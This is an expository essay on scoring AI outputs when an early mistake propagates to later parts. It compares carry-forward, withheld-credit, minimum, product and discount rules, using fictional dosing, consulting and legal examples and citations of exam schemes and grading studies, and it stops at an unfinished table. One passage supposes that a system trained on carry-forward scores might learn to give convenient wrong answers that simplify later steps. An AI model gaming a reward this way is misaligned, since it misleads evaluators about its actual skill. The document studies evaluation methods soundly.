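Raters can't assume that everything after a mistake is wrong. Another consulting task asks for the effect of a 12% cut in manufacturing costs and says to accept the plan if it saves at least 10%. The reported cost is 110 rupees per unit, but 7 rupees of that are overhead that the agent should exclude. An agent that misses this calculates a drop from 110 to 96.80 rupees instead of from 103 to 90.64. Both of its unit costs are wrong, but the saving is 12% either way, so its percentage and its decision to accept the plan are right.

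An agent can also reach the right answer by luck. In the shipping task, the fixed contract is cheaper only if fuel costs more than about $611 per ton. The task's author expected the price to vary between $600 and $650. At $605, market rates would be cheaper, at $9.851 million, so an agent that had used the old $400 price would still make the right recommendation. The wrong price would be an error, but the rater would have no wrong recommendation to trace back to it.

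To conclude that one mistake caused another, a rater needs a link between them, such as a number that the later part reuses or a sentence that gives the earlier claim as its reason. The order of the mistakes is not enough. If a plan gives the wrong weight and later says to stop the infusion when systolic pressure falls below 40, the second mistake does not follow from the first.

Links between errors are harder to test in written advice than in arithmetic, because nobody can recalculate the advice. Suppose a plan says that a patient with kidney disease has healthy kidneys, and recommends a blood test only after a week. A clinician might conclude that the first error caused the second, but the system might recommend a week even for patients with kidney disease. If the plan gives normal kidney function as the reason for the timing, that is good evidence of a link. Without such a reason, the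 rater should mark the link as uncertain. The panel could also give the system the corrected fact and have it write a new plan, though one new answer is weak evidence if the system's answers vary from run to run.

### How closely people agree on where an error began

Agreement on the origin of a failure can be low, especially when an AI agent has taken many steps. In LongRCA Bench, agreement was 66.1% on which role in the system was responsible but only 40.3% on the exact step. TRAJDEBUG reports a kappa of 0.538 for the errors and 0.378 for what became of them. CodeTracer and TrajAudit report higher figures, 0.73 and 0.78 respectively.

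Ranking the studies by these numbers would be a mistake because a percentage includes matches that happen by chance, whereas kappa adjusts for them. The studies also differ in who labelled the errors, how long the records were, how they defined the origin and which cases they left out.

Each of these can greatly change the result. People who wrote the definitions together will probably agree more often than people who have only read them. Raters can more easily pick the same step from a record of ten steps than from one of 200. Definitions matter because an error's origin is often spread over several steps. In the shipping task, one rater might choose the step where the agent read the policy file and overlooked the rule, while another might choose the next step, where it put $400 into the calculation. They would count as disagreeing even though they had found the same mistake.

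Leaving out unclear cases can raise agreement without making anyone better at the task. Suppose two people label 100 failures and choose the same step for 60 of them. If the researchers then drop 20 of the disputed failures as too ambiguous, agreement rises from 60% to 75%.

Low agreement on the exact step is less of a problem for scoring than it may seem, because raters only have to agree on which faults belong together to count them as one error. The two people who chose neighbouring steps in the shipping task would probably agree that the wrong surcharge, total and recommendation all come from the old fuel price. A panel should therefore measure agreement on the grouping separately from agreement on the step. A developer who wants to repair the agent may still need the exact step.

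### Two sufficient causes

The counterfactual test can fail if two earlier mistakes are each enough to cause the same fault. Suppose the hospital allows no more than 420 mg of the fictional drug. A plan gives the patient's weight as 88 kg instead of 80 kg and uses 6 mg per kilogram instead of 5, so its dose is 528 mg, well over the limit.

| Correction | Dose | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 × 6 = 528 mg | no |
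| Weight only | 80 × 6 = 480 mg | no |
| Amount per kilogram only | 88 × 5 = 440 mg | no |
| Both | 80 × 5 = 400 mg | yes |

When either of two mistakes is enough to cause an overdose, a rater who corrects one at a time might conclude that neither caused it, since the dose stays too high each time. She has to correct both together, and can then restore each one alone to show that it is enough to cause the overdose. The panel should record two root-cause errors and link the excessive dose to both, but list that dose as only one fault. If each rater instead picks the mistake that seems more important, they will disagree about the cause even though they understand the plan the same way.

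This differs from a case in which one mistake has no effect. If the plan gives the weight as 88 kg in its introduction but calculates the dose from 95 kg, correcting the 88 kg does not change the dose.

A system can also abandon a mistake. Ma and colleagues describe a proof in which DeepSeek R1 began with incorrect equations, then started again and reached a valid result. Human markers grade the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader penalised the early errors heavily and could give a mark near zero. The final proof didn't depend on the false start, so no later fault should be traced to it.

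### A missed chance to notice the mistake

Sometimes a system gets a clear warning about an earlier mistake and doesn't correct it. Suppose a dosing plan uses a weight of 88 kg, then quotes the patient's chart weight of 80 kg, and still calculates the dose from 88 kg. The wrong weight caused the wrong dose, but the panel has to decide whether ignoring the chart is a second error.

There is a good case for recording a second error here. The system had new information that contradicted the weight it was using, and a careful clinician would have stopped to find out which weight was right. A developer would also want to know about it, because teaching the system to convert pounds correctly won't teach it to act on contradictions.

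But a panel that applies this idea too broadly will bring back the double penalties it wanted to avoid, because every later step offers some chance to catch an earlier error. Output A, for example, would lose one point for the wrong weight and another for not noticing it when calculating the dose, even though multiplying 88 by 5 gives no new reason to doubt the 88.

The panel can count a later fault as a separate error if the agent overlooked new evidence or neglected an explicit duty to check. For example, the consulting task about manufacturing costs requires agents to reconcile inconsistencies between the files, so an agent that overlooks a contradiction has failed a requirement of the task. If the guide has a separate criterion for that check, a rater can mark it as failed and still attribute the wrong costs to the original mistake. If there is neither such a criterion nor a visible contradiction,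 the rater should record only the original mistake.

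## Scoring later parts after an earlier mistake

Once raters have traced several faults to one mistake, the panel must decide how many points the later parts should earn. One option is the carry-forward rule, under which raters mark later work as if the earlier result were correct. School and university examiners call this "error carried forward" or "follow-through".

Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* explains that the rule is meant to stop a learner from losing marks more than once for the same mistake. The rule also lets an exam measure more, because a student who makes a mistake in the first line of a chemistry problem may still know how to do the rest, and marking against the answer key alone would hide that. In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study of a university exam, teaching assistants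 were told to redo later calculations with the student's own wrong value. They typically gave full credit if the student had used the right method from there on.

### Applying the rule step by step

Raters can follow a fixed procedure:

1. List the parts of the output and note which earlier parts each one uses. Score them in an order that never puts a part before one it depends on.
2. Score the first part against the answer key. If it is wrong, charge the mistake there.
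3. For each later part, take the results that the output itself gave earlier and work out what should follow from them.
4. Give credit if the output's result matches. If it doesn't, the part contains a new mistake, so charge that mistake here.
5. Record the reason for any credit that rests on a wrong earlier result.

The carry-forward rule differs from ordinary scoring in the third step. In the fictional dosing plan, the volume is the dose divided by 4 mg per mL. A rater who uses the key compares every plan's volume with 400 ÷ 4 = 100 mL. A rater who uses the carry-forward rule divides the plan's own dose by 4, which gives 440 ÷ 4 = 110 mL for outputs A and B. In general, if f is the correct method for a part, x is the correct earlier result and x′ is the output's own earlier result, the rater compares the output's answer with f(x) when using the key and with f(x′) when using the carry-forward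 rule.

| Part | What the rater expects | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 176 ÷ 2.2 = 80 kg | 88 kg, 0 points | 88 kg, 0 points |
| Dose | 88 × 5 = 440 mg | 440 mg, 1 point | 440 mg, 1 point |
| Volume | 440 ÷ 4 = 110 mL | 110 mL, 1 point | 110 mL, 1 point |
| Rate | 110 ÷ 2 = 55 mL/h | 55 mL/h, 1 point | 27.5 mL/h, 0 points |
| Monitoring | sound advice | sound, 1 point | sound, 1 point |
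| **Points** | | **4** | **3** |

Both plans scored 1 out of 5 when marked against the key. Under the new scoring, B loses a point for its second mistake, and fixing that mistake would raise its score to 4. The new scores reflect the number of mistakes more accurately, but they are less useful for judging danger, because output A gets 4 out of 5 for a plan that would still give the patient 10% too much of the drug.

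Exam markers have a shorthand for the fifth step. *Marking Exam Papers* (2021), the James Watt School of Engineering's rules for engineering exams at the University of Glasgow, suggests writing "allow" next to an answer that the marker accepts because of an earlier mistake. A panel could write "correct for 88 kg" so that another rater can check the decision and the panel can recalculate the score if it later changes the rule.

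The third step matters even when the earlier result is not a mistake. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), AI graders took marks off for file names that differed from the model solution, although the students had correctly created those files in an earlier question. An AI agent can lose marks in the same way if it names a folder "results" where the reference solution has "output", because every later command that uses the folder will differ from the reference even if it is correct.

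### Where marking schemes stop following a mistake

Cambridge International limits the rule to marks labelled "e.c.f." in the mark scheme, so the scheme's writers decide in advance where markers may carry an error forward. A panel could label the dose, volume and rate in the same way. It should probably not label a criterion such as "the dose is safe for this patient", because safety depends on the real patient, not on the weight in the plan.

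At Glasgow, the limit depends on how serious the mistake is. After a minor slip in arithmetic or copying, markers give full marks less a small deduction if everything else is right. They stop marking after a major error, or after one that substantially changes a later part, though the candidate may be able to recover further on. The school's example is a vibrating system that is underdamped, so it swings back and forth as it settles. If a candidate's mistake makes the system look overdamped, so that it settles slowly without swinging, the later working earns no marks because it needs different mathematics. Markers would also have to develop a new solution to a problem the examiners never set, which the school doesn't expect them to do.

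The Scottish Qualifications Authority's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) requires markers to consider all the work after an error, even if the candidate showed a fundamental misunderstanding early on. They award marks only if that work is about as difficult as the same step in the model solution.

The two tests can give very different scores. Suppose a third dosing plan multiplies the pounds by 2.2 instead of dividing and gets 387 kg. If a marker considers this a major error, the dose, volume and rate earn nothing under the Glasgow rule. They can all earn credit under the Scottish rule, because multiplying 387 by 5 is no easier than multiplying 80 by 5. The Scottish test seems better for a panel that wants to know which steps an AI system can carry out. Withholding credit for three sound steps because the first mistake was serious brings back much of the repeated penalty. The Glasgow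 limit makes more sense when the mistake has turned the rest of the work into a different task.

#### Mistakes that make the rest easier

A mistake can remove the difficult part of a problem. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave AI models university physics problems with diagrams. In one, a horizontal force acts on an object on a slope. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, and so lost many of the later marks. A full carry-forward rule would have restored some of those marks, but perhaps too many, because a model that misreads the diagram this way never has to show that it can split the force into a part along the slope and a part pressing into it, as the correct reading requires.

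Markers for the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving qualification, can award fewer follow-through marks when an error makes the question much simpler. According to the *Mathematics applications and interpretation paper 1 TZ2 SL markscheme*, they should consider what each mark is for and how it applies to the simplified question. In the slope problem, that would mean withholding the mark for splitting the force but still giving the mark for a correct final calculation. Scottish markers use a double cross-tick for correct work that earns no marks because an earlier mistake made it too easy.

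#### Results that the author should have noticed

A careful clinician would have stopped at the weight of 387 kg, because nobody weighs more in kilograms than in pounds. The same IB scheme withholds the mark for a final answer if the error leads to an impossible value, such as a probability greater than 1. IB's *Mathematical studies paper 1 SL markscheme* extends this to "extremely unrealistic" results, such as a negative distance. If the panel treated the rate as the plan's final answer and adopted this rule, the plan with 387 kg would lose one point for the weight and another for the rate of 242 mL/h, and score 3 out of 5. Output A would keep its 4 points because 88 kg is a plausible weight.

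Panels can make the same exception for an agent that ignores a visible contradiction. The guide has to define the exception beforehand, since one rater may find 200 kg unrealistic while another has treated patients of that weight. Raters can all apply a limit like "more kilograms than pounds" in the same way.

Some tasks include enough information to detect an earlier mistake. In Scottish exam questions that begin "Show that", the candidate knows the result to reach, and the last mark is normally not available after an earlier error. Similarly, an AI agent that has to reconcile accounts with a bank balance of $12,400 and reports a total of $11,900 could have found its mistake by comparing the two figures.

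#### How finely the panel divides the work

The rule's effect also depends on how the work is divided into parts. Under the IB scheme with the probability example, a candidate who makes an error within a question part can still earn method marks for work in that part that uses the error, but no further accuracy marks. Follow-through applies to later parts. If the dosing guide had a single four-point part called "calculates the infusion rate", a rater following these rules could give output A only method marks for its dose, volume and rate. With four separate parts, the same calculations earn full credit. Two panels that both say they carry errors forward can therefore give the same plan different scores.

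### Software that recalculates the expected answer

Computer-marked exams can carry out the third step automatically. Inspera's *Applying Error Carry Forward in Numerical simulation and Symbolic math questions* describes a question with three answers, each double the number before it. If the starting number is 5, the right answers are 10, 20 and 40. A student who enters 12, 24 and 48 has made only one mistake.

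To give credit for the 24, the author of the question defines an additional variable:

> gamma_ecf = beta × 2

Here beta is whatever the student entered, so gamma_ecf is 24. A similar variable for delta doubles the student's gamma. Beta needs no such variable because it depends only on the starting number, which is fixed. The program first compares an answer with the ordinary solution and checks it against the additional variable only if the two don't match. The author chooses whether matching the additional variable earns full or partial credit.

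Numbas, another online testing system, handles this more generally, as Numbas' *Adaptive marking* explains. The program replaces a variable in the question with the student's earlier answer and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the dosing plan, replacing the weight with 88 would change the expected dose, volume and rate. Question authors can make Numbas do this every time, or have it try the ordinary marking first and keep whichever gives more credit.

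Accepting either version can give an output credit for an answer that doesn't follow from its own earlier one. Suppose output C gives the weight as 88 kg but the dose as 400 mg, followed by 100 mL and 50 mL/h. All three later numbers match the key, so software that checks the key first awards C 4 out of 5. A rater who followed the five steps strictly would expect 440 mg, count the 400 mg as a new mistake and give C 3.

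There are reasons for both scores. The stated weight does not support the dose, and a correct number that doesn't follow from the work may be luck. The human markers in the study by Donaldson and colleagues gave zero when a model forced a correct final value out of flawed steps. But the strict rule puts C below A, even though C would give the patient the right dose and A would not. A sensible compromise is to give credit for the dose and record the contradiction between the two numbers under a separate consistency criterion, if the guide has one. The panel has to choose a rule itself, because otherwise the software's default setting will determine the score.

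According to Numbas, some wrong answers also make later parts too easy. If a question asks for x and then for f(x), a student can ignore the first part and enter an x for which she already knows f(x). An AI system trained on carry-forward scores could similarly learn to give round numbers that simplify the later steps, even if nobody intended this. One solution is to list the wrong answers that question authors expect and carry forward only those. The dosing guide might carry forward 88 kg, which comes from dividing by 2, but not 100 kg, which makes the later arithmetic easy and has no obvious explanation.

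### Diagnoses, clauses and other results without numbers

An expert has to judge whether the later part would be sound if the earlier claim were true, because no formula can calculate the right treatment for a wrong diagnosis. Suppose an AI system diagnoses pneumonia in a patient who has heart failure, then recommends a suitable antibiotic at the right dose. A carry-forward rule gives credit for the treatment because it is right for pneumonia, even though it won't help the patient's heart.

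Experts can disagree about how far to follow such a claim. One clinician imagines a typical patient with pneumonia. Another imagines this patient, with her swollen legs and normal temperature, and can't see why anyone would prescribe an antibiotic. The guide therefore has to specify which facts change and which stay the same:

> *Treatment.* Judge the treatment as if the diagnosis in the plan were correct. Leave all other facts about the patient unchanged, including allergies and kidney function. Give no credit for treatment if the diagnosis leaves no treatment decisions to make. Judge safety separately, based on the patient's actual condition.

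The third sentence covers mistakes that make later parts easier. For example, if a system labels a sick patient healthy and recommends no treatment, its answers are consistent, but they don't show that it can choose the right treatment for a sick patient.

#### What evaluations of medical AI have done

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) comes close to stating a rule for scoring later parts after an earlier mistake. The study compared Doctorina, a commercial medical AI system, with eight physicians and four general AI models on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Physician reviewers rated the recommended tests and the initial treatment "independently of diagnostic correctness", on a five-step scale from excellent to very poor. Several of the study's authors work for Doctorina or helped to develop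 it.

By rating tests and treatment separately from the diagnosis, the reviewers kept information they would have lost if they had automatically failed every plan with a wrong diagnosis. Doctorina's leading diagnosis did not match the reference in 27 cases, including two in which it produced no valid diagnosis. In 14 cases with a wrong diagnosis, the reviewers still rated both the tests and the treatment as good or excellent. In 23 others, the diagnosis was right but at least one of the two ratings fell below good. A correct diagnosis correlated only weakly with the ratings for tests (0.24) and treatment (0.14).

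Even so, this was not a full carry-forward rule. The reviewers compared each plan with a reference for the patient's true condition, so a treatment that suited only the wrong diagnosis did not qualify for credit. The 14 plans probably did well because the wrong diagnoses were close to the correct ones. In 23 of the 27 cases, Doctorina's leading diagnosis was on the reference list of reasonable alternatives, and related conditions often require similar tests and drugs. Nkansah and colleagues kept only one rating per output, so nobody can tell whether different reviewers would have interpreted "independently" the same way.

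Other medical evaluations score later parts against a reference answer, whatever the system diagnosed. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), raters judged investigations, treatments and follow-up "compared to the answer key". *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) scores the diagnosis and the treatment separately, but it also compares the treatment with a verified one. Even with separate scores, a system can therefore lose credit twice for one wrong diagnosis when both scores depend on the true disease.

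Some rules can be read either way. The scoring guide in *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital for testing AI systems, reserves the lowest level for treatment inconsistent with the "current diagnostic conclusion", or with the severity, stage or risk of the illness. A plan that fits the system's own wrong diagnosis can avoid the lowest level if the "conclusion" is that diagnosis, but may not if it is the diagnosis in the patient's record. The guide could settle this by specifying which diagnosis applies.

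*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test that uses AI reasoning about sound recordings, has a more explicit but mostly opposite rule. Annotators accept a later step that merely restates or organises a mistaken claim, but mark it wrong if it uses the claim to support a conclusion or rule out an answer. If a system reports a dog's bark that isn't in the recording and then chooses an answer because of the bark, they mark both steps wrong, whereas a carry-forward rule would give the second step credit. They also give the second step the same error type as the first, so the record still shows that the two errors have one cause.

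#### A legal answer that stops too early

The same issue arises in legal work. Suppose a lease allows a tenant to leave after the first year with three months' notice. An AI system misreads the clause as allowing her to leave during the first year, advises her to go now and correctly works out when the notice period would end. Under a carry-forward rule, raters deduct credit only once, for the misreading, because the advice to leave follows from it and the end date is correct.

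German law examiners already carry errors forward, but Nagl points out that a wrong decision can lead a candidate to leave out a later part entirely. A candidate who wrongly concludes that there is no valid contract may never discuss damages, so the examiner has no reasoning on damages to score.

Missing parts are a problem even when the first decision is defensible. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who argues perfectly for a defensible no gets 4 out of 10 if B counts against her. If B doesn't count, she gets 4 out of 4, a perfect score for less than half the work. Neither is fair, so the examiner needs a separate rule for the total. Task writers can avoid this problem by asking for an auxiliary opinion, in which the candidate answers B in case her answer to A is wrong.

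Nagl also warns against choosing the best-scoring path through an answer that contradicts itself, which is a good reason to be cautious with software that keeps whichever version gives more credit. There is little evidence on how well machines apply any of these rules to legal answers, since Nagl found no automatic grader that anyone had tested on follow-on errors.

### Why graders disagree about the rule

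In a physics study, Donaldson and colleagues gave AI graders handwritten solutions with deliberate flaws. One solution used 0.16 m for the distance between two charged plates instead of the correct 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker awarded 1 out of 5 because the wrong distance made the field and the acceleration wrong too.

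Both graders noticed the slip, so they seem to have disagreed about its consequences. The strength of a uniform field is the voltage divided by the distance, so the field and the acceleration would each be about 6% too low. This error doesn't make the later work easier or produce an impossible value. Under Glasgow's rules, 0.16 would probably count as a copying slip and lose little credit, and under the Scottish rules it would lose one mark as a transcription error. By those standards, the AI grader's score is more conventional. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria. The example has only one human marker and one solution, so it can't show how often people disagree about this.

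A much larger study also found problems with applying the rule. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 graded 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university exam. A second examiner had checked the official marks. GPT-5.5's total scores correlated closely with the examiners', at 0.91 to 0.97, but the paper lists the treatment of carried-forward errors among six recurring sources of larger disagreements. GPT-5.5 could recognise the earlier error and still apply the rule differently from the examiner.

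This happened although the scoring guides contained carry-forward rules and the AI grader had instructions not to penalise the same carried error repeatedly. Pathak and colleagues recommend stating the rules as explicitly as possible. They don't report how many disagreements came from carried errors, so the effect could be small. In the second round of grading, exact agreement was 70% over all question parts but only 33% where the official mark was partial credit, which can result from many things besides carried errors.

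*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with experts on 224 high-school mathematics answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert score by two points or more in 64 cases. In 26 of these, they disagreed about how severely to treat an error, and Gemini often gave follow-through credit that the experts refused. Mao and colleagues consider this credit unwarranted because it rewarded reasoning that was not in the answer. A rater scoring a dosing plan can make the same mistake by assuming that a number came from the wrong weight when the plan shows no calculation.

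When one version of the instructions asked the AI grader to continue incomplete or unclear reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring, the share of scores that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. By contrast, when a second person scored 50 of the answers with the same guide, the two human scores matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points. People who share a guide can evidently agree well on this kind of work, though Mao and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 answers contained a carried error.

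Panels can check for this disagreement before the real scoring by including plans like A, B and C among the practice outputs. If one clinician gives plan A 4 points and another gives it 1, they probably have different rules in mind, and more practice at checking arithmetic won't make their scores agree.

### Testing each stage with a correct earlier result

A panel can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the system the correct result of each earlier stage. It asks separate questions instead of only asking for a complete dosing plan. For example, it can give the patient's weight as 80 kg and ask for the dose in one question, and give the dose as 400 mg and ask for the volume in another. Raters can then score every answer against the ordinary key.

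Exams sometimes include a partial version of this. In the statistics exam in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), some later tasks supplied an intermediate value for students who had not solved the earlier one. When a language model wrote feedback on the answers, it repeatedly worked from the wrong input in such tasks. Students may still use their own value, so a grader has to know which value an answer started from. A panel can remove this uncertainty by asking the AI each question in a new conversation.

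Testing each stage separately shows what a system can do at that stage. Output B divided the volume by 4 hours instead of 2. If the same system is given a volume of 100 mL and a duration of 2 hours and answers 25 mL/h, it probably has a problem with that step. If it answers 50 mL/h, the mistake may arise only in a long plan, where the system has to keep track of the duration while doing other things. The panel should repeat the question to tell these two cases apart.

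The method also makes comparisons fairer. Under a carry-forward rule, one system may have to treat pneumonia and another heart failure, because each continues from its own diagnosis. If both are given the correct diagnosis, they have to treat the same disease. Clinicians also no longer need to imagine that a patient has an illness she doesn't have, which helps considerably with treatment plans and legal opinions. But they have more answers to score. For 100 dosing cases, separate questions about dose, volume and rate add 300 answers.

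But a system can score well on each stage separately and still do poorly on the whole task. Suppose it gets each of the four calculations right 95% of the time when it starts from a correct value. If the mistakes are independent, it gets all four right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81% of plans, so almost one plan in five contains an error. The real share of fully correct plans could be higher if the mistakes cluster in the same difficult cases, or lower if the system has trouble passing results from one step to the next, so it has to be measured on complete plans.

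Correct inputs also prevent the panel from seeing whether the system notices its own mistakes. To test this, a panel can deliberately supply a wrong result. It might give the weight as 88 kg, include a chart that lists 80 kg, and see whether the system questions the difference or calculates a dose of 440 mg.

A system has less to work out when its task is divided into stages. In the consulting task about shipping costs, for example, an agent that is given the current fuel price does not have to discover that the price in the file is out of date.

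## When later parts should lose credit too

Under a carry-forward rule, output A scores 4 out of 5 for a plan that gives the patient 440 mg of the drug instead of 400 mg. Some evaluations therefore use a withheld-credit rule, under which a part earns credit only if it and everything it depends on are right.

Output A uses the wrong weight, so it gets no points for the weight or for the dose, volume and rate, which depend on it. It gets a point only for the monitoring advice, and the plan scores 1 out of 5.

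That is also A's score against the answer key, but the two methods score output C differently. C gave the weight as 88 kg and then the correct dose, volume and rate. It scores 4 out of 5 against the key and 1 under the withheld-credit rule. The lower score is reasonable if the system copied 400 mg from a similar case, because copying could produce a wrong dose for the next patient, but it is harsh if "88" was a typing error that affected nothing else.

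### Conclusions without support

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, tested 25 AI systems on 102 research questions. Each question has a short answer, but reaching it takes 12 intermediate conclusions on average. One question starts from a photo of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame to a military aircraft, a museum and the Smithsonian Institution. A system that mistakes the phone for a Samsung might still mention the Smithsonian, which is on the checklist, although nothing in its answer leads there. Guo and colleagues argue that such matches may be guesses, shortcuts or chance, so they withhold the credit:

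> s = a × s₁ × s₂ × …

Here a is 1 if the response states a conclusion correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the credits of the conclusions it directly depends on. If one prerequisite fails, the product is 0, and every later conclusion that depends on it, directly or indirectly, also gets 0. The Dependency-Aware Checklist Score averages s over the conclusions in each question, then over all questions. The plain checklist score averages a the same way.

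| System | Plain checklist score (%) | With dependencies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.4 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.7 | 37.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash falls from first place to fourth. The confidence intervals of the top four overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence about which system is better, but it shows that the choice of rule can change which system leads a close ranking. Among systems that answered at least 5% of the questions correctly, the loss ranged from 3.0 to 8.9 points.

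The rule also penalizes answers that skip a step. A system that worked out a prerequisite but didn't mention it loses credit for everything that depends on it. For example, a dosing plan could multiply 176 lb by 2.27 mg per pound and arrive at 400 mg without ever giving the weight in kilograms. Every number would be right, but under a strict reading the plan would score 1 out of 5. The guide should say that a plan meets a prerequisite if it gets past that step correctly using another method.

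Disagreements between raters spread to later parts in the same way. Suppose one rater accepts 79.8 kg for the weight and another insists on 80 kg. They give the plan 5 and 4 points under a carry-forward rule, but 5 and 1 under the withheld-credit rule.

### Essential criteria

Some requirements matter more than others even when nothing else depends on them. A plan without a stopping rule can still list the right signs to check at the right interval, but few clinicians would want to use it.

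Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, deal with this in a scoring scheme for AI-generated office tasks. They first apply the same product rule to each criterion. Then they sort the criteria into groups and score each group:

> group score = p × e

Here p is the share of the group's criteria that earn credit, and e is 1 if all the essential criteria earn credit and 0 otherwise. The total score is a weighted average of the group scores. If the three monitoring criteria formed a group and the stopping rule were essential, a plan that met only the other two would get 0 for the group instead of 2/3.

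Groups that can fail in this way carry at most half the total weight, so an output with a fatal error can still score 50% or more. Hao and colleagues therefore keep a separate verdict, in which an output passes only if it meets every mandatory requirement. They don't report how much the product rule changed their scores.

### Minimum or product

So far each part has been either right or wrong, so multiplying the credits gives the same result as taking the lowest. The two methods differ once a part can earn partial credit.

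Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, use the lowest. Their 300 programming tasks each combine two to eight related changes to a software project, and automatic tests check each change. The credit for a change is

> c = min(ℓ, c₁, c₂, …)

where ℓ is the share of its own tests that pass and c₁, c₂ and so on are the credits of the changes it depends on. If an earlier change earns 0.4 and a later one passes 90% of its tests, the later one also gets 0.4. The average over all changes is called Graph Credit.

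Take a chain of four parts that would earn 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1 if raters judged each one separately:

| Rule | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part separately | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With the minimum, the flaw in part 3 doesn't reduce the credit any further, because part 1 has already limited it to 0.5. With the product, the second flaw does reduce the credit, but penalties compound quickly. In a chain of ten parts that are each 90% right, the last part gets 0.9 under the minimum and 0.35 under the product.

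The product can also penalize the same mistake twice. If two sound calculations use the same half-right weight and a third part uses both calculations, the third part gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although there is only one flaw. The minimum gives it 0.5. For partial credit, the minimum is usually safer, if the panel accepts that it can hide a second mistake.

Li and colleagues ran eight models with two agent programs. The plain share of tests passed was higher than Graph Credit in all 16 combinations, by 7.2 to 16.8 points (10.5 on average). The rankings changed less than the scores. With OpenCode, one of the agent programs, the top four models kept their order, while MiniMax-2.7 dropped from fifth to seventh and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from seventh to fifth.

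When the tests are thorough and the dependency is doubtful, a programmer could fairly argue that a change works if it passes its tests, whatever happened to earlier changes. Li and colleagues inferred dependencies from the code that changes shared and the order in which developers merged them. When they checked this method against expert judgment in 30 projects, only 38% of the 50 highest-ranked links were dependencies the experts had identified, so some of the credit they withheld may have been deserved.

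Still, Graph Credit had a rank correlation of 0.82 with whether the agent solved the whole task, compared with 0.69 for a score that ignored dependencies. Li and colleagues didn't test a product.

### Discounts instead of zeros

A panel doesn't have to choose between full credit and none. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce the credit by an amount that depends on how closely two criteria are connected. Their term "false credit propagation" covers any reward or penalty that counts although the condition for it is missing. They distinguish three types of dependency:

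- *Weak*: the later criterion keeps 60% of its credit if the earlier one fails.
- *Strong*: it keeps 20%.
- *Activation*: it keeps nothing, because it applies only if the earlier condition holds. A penalty for not mentioning medical uncertainty, for example, makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

For a criterion with one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

> q = p × (q₁ + (1 − q₁) × λ)

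where p is the criterion's own score between 0 and 1, q₁ is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share that remains if the prerequisite fails (0.6, 0.2 or 0). With several prerequisites, there is one such bracket for each, and they are multiplied together.

In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler limit for mathematical proofs. They grade each claim from 0 to 4, and a claim whose prerequisite gets less than 3 can earn at most 2, or half credit. They also forbid deducting separately for any gap that has already lowered a grade.

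These rules give output A very different scores, if each later part earns 1 for its method before any adjustment:

| Rule | Weight | Dose | Volume | Rate | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak dependency | 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1 | 3.38 |
| Half-credit limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Strong dependency | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1 | 2.05 |
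| Withheld credit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a chain like this one, each part's discount depends only on the part directly before it, so the penalty gets smaller the further a part is from the original error. Oddly, this gives the rate, the number the nurse enters into the pump, more credit than the dose. A panel that wants to avoid this could link every later part directly to the weight, or use the half-credit limit.

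Any of these rules can do harm if the list of dependencies is wrong. Lv and colleagues had two people check 180 of their links, and 91.7% were valid, but the check didn't cover missing links. A model they trained with randomly rearranged links scored slightly lower on a set of medical conversations than one trained without links (55.8 against 56.7).

### Choosing by purpose

A panel that wants to find out which skills a system has should deduct credit for each error only once. If later parts also lose credit because of an earlier error, the scores won't show that output B made a second mistake, the same problem that came from marking against the answer key.

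If the panel is judging whether someone can use the output, a fatal error should fail the whole output. With an average, sound monitoring advice can raise the score of an answer that recommends an overdose, even though the advice doesn't make the overdose safe for the patient.

Choosing a rule is harder when the scores are used to train a system, because the system will adapt to whatever the rule rewards. With carry-forward scoring, getting the weight right earns one point out of five, the same as any other step. Withholding credit makes the weight worth four points, since the dose, volume and rate depend on it. But once the system gets the weight wrong, it earns nothing for doing the next three steps well, so it learns little about them from those attempts.

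Experiments by Lv and colleagues suggest that a middle course can work better. They trained two small models with the same judgments on each criterion and changed only how they combined those judgments into a reward. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal tasks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
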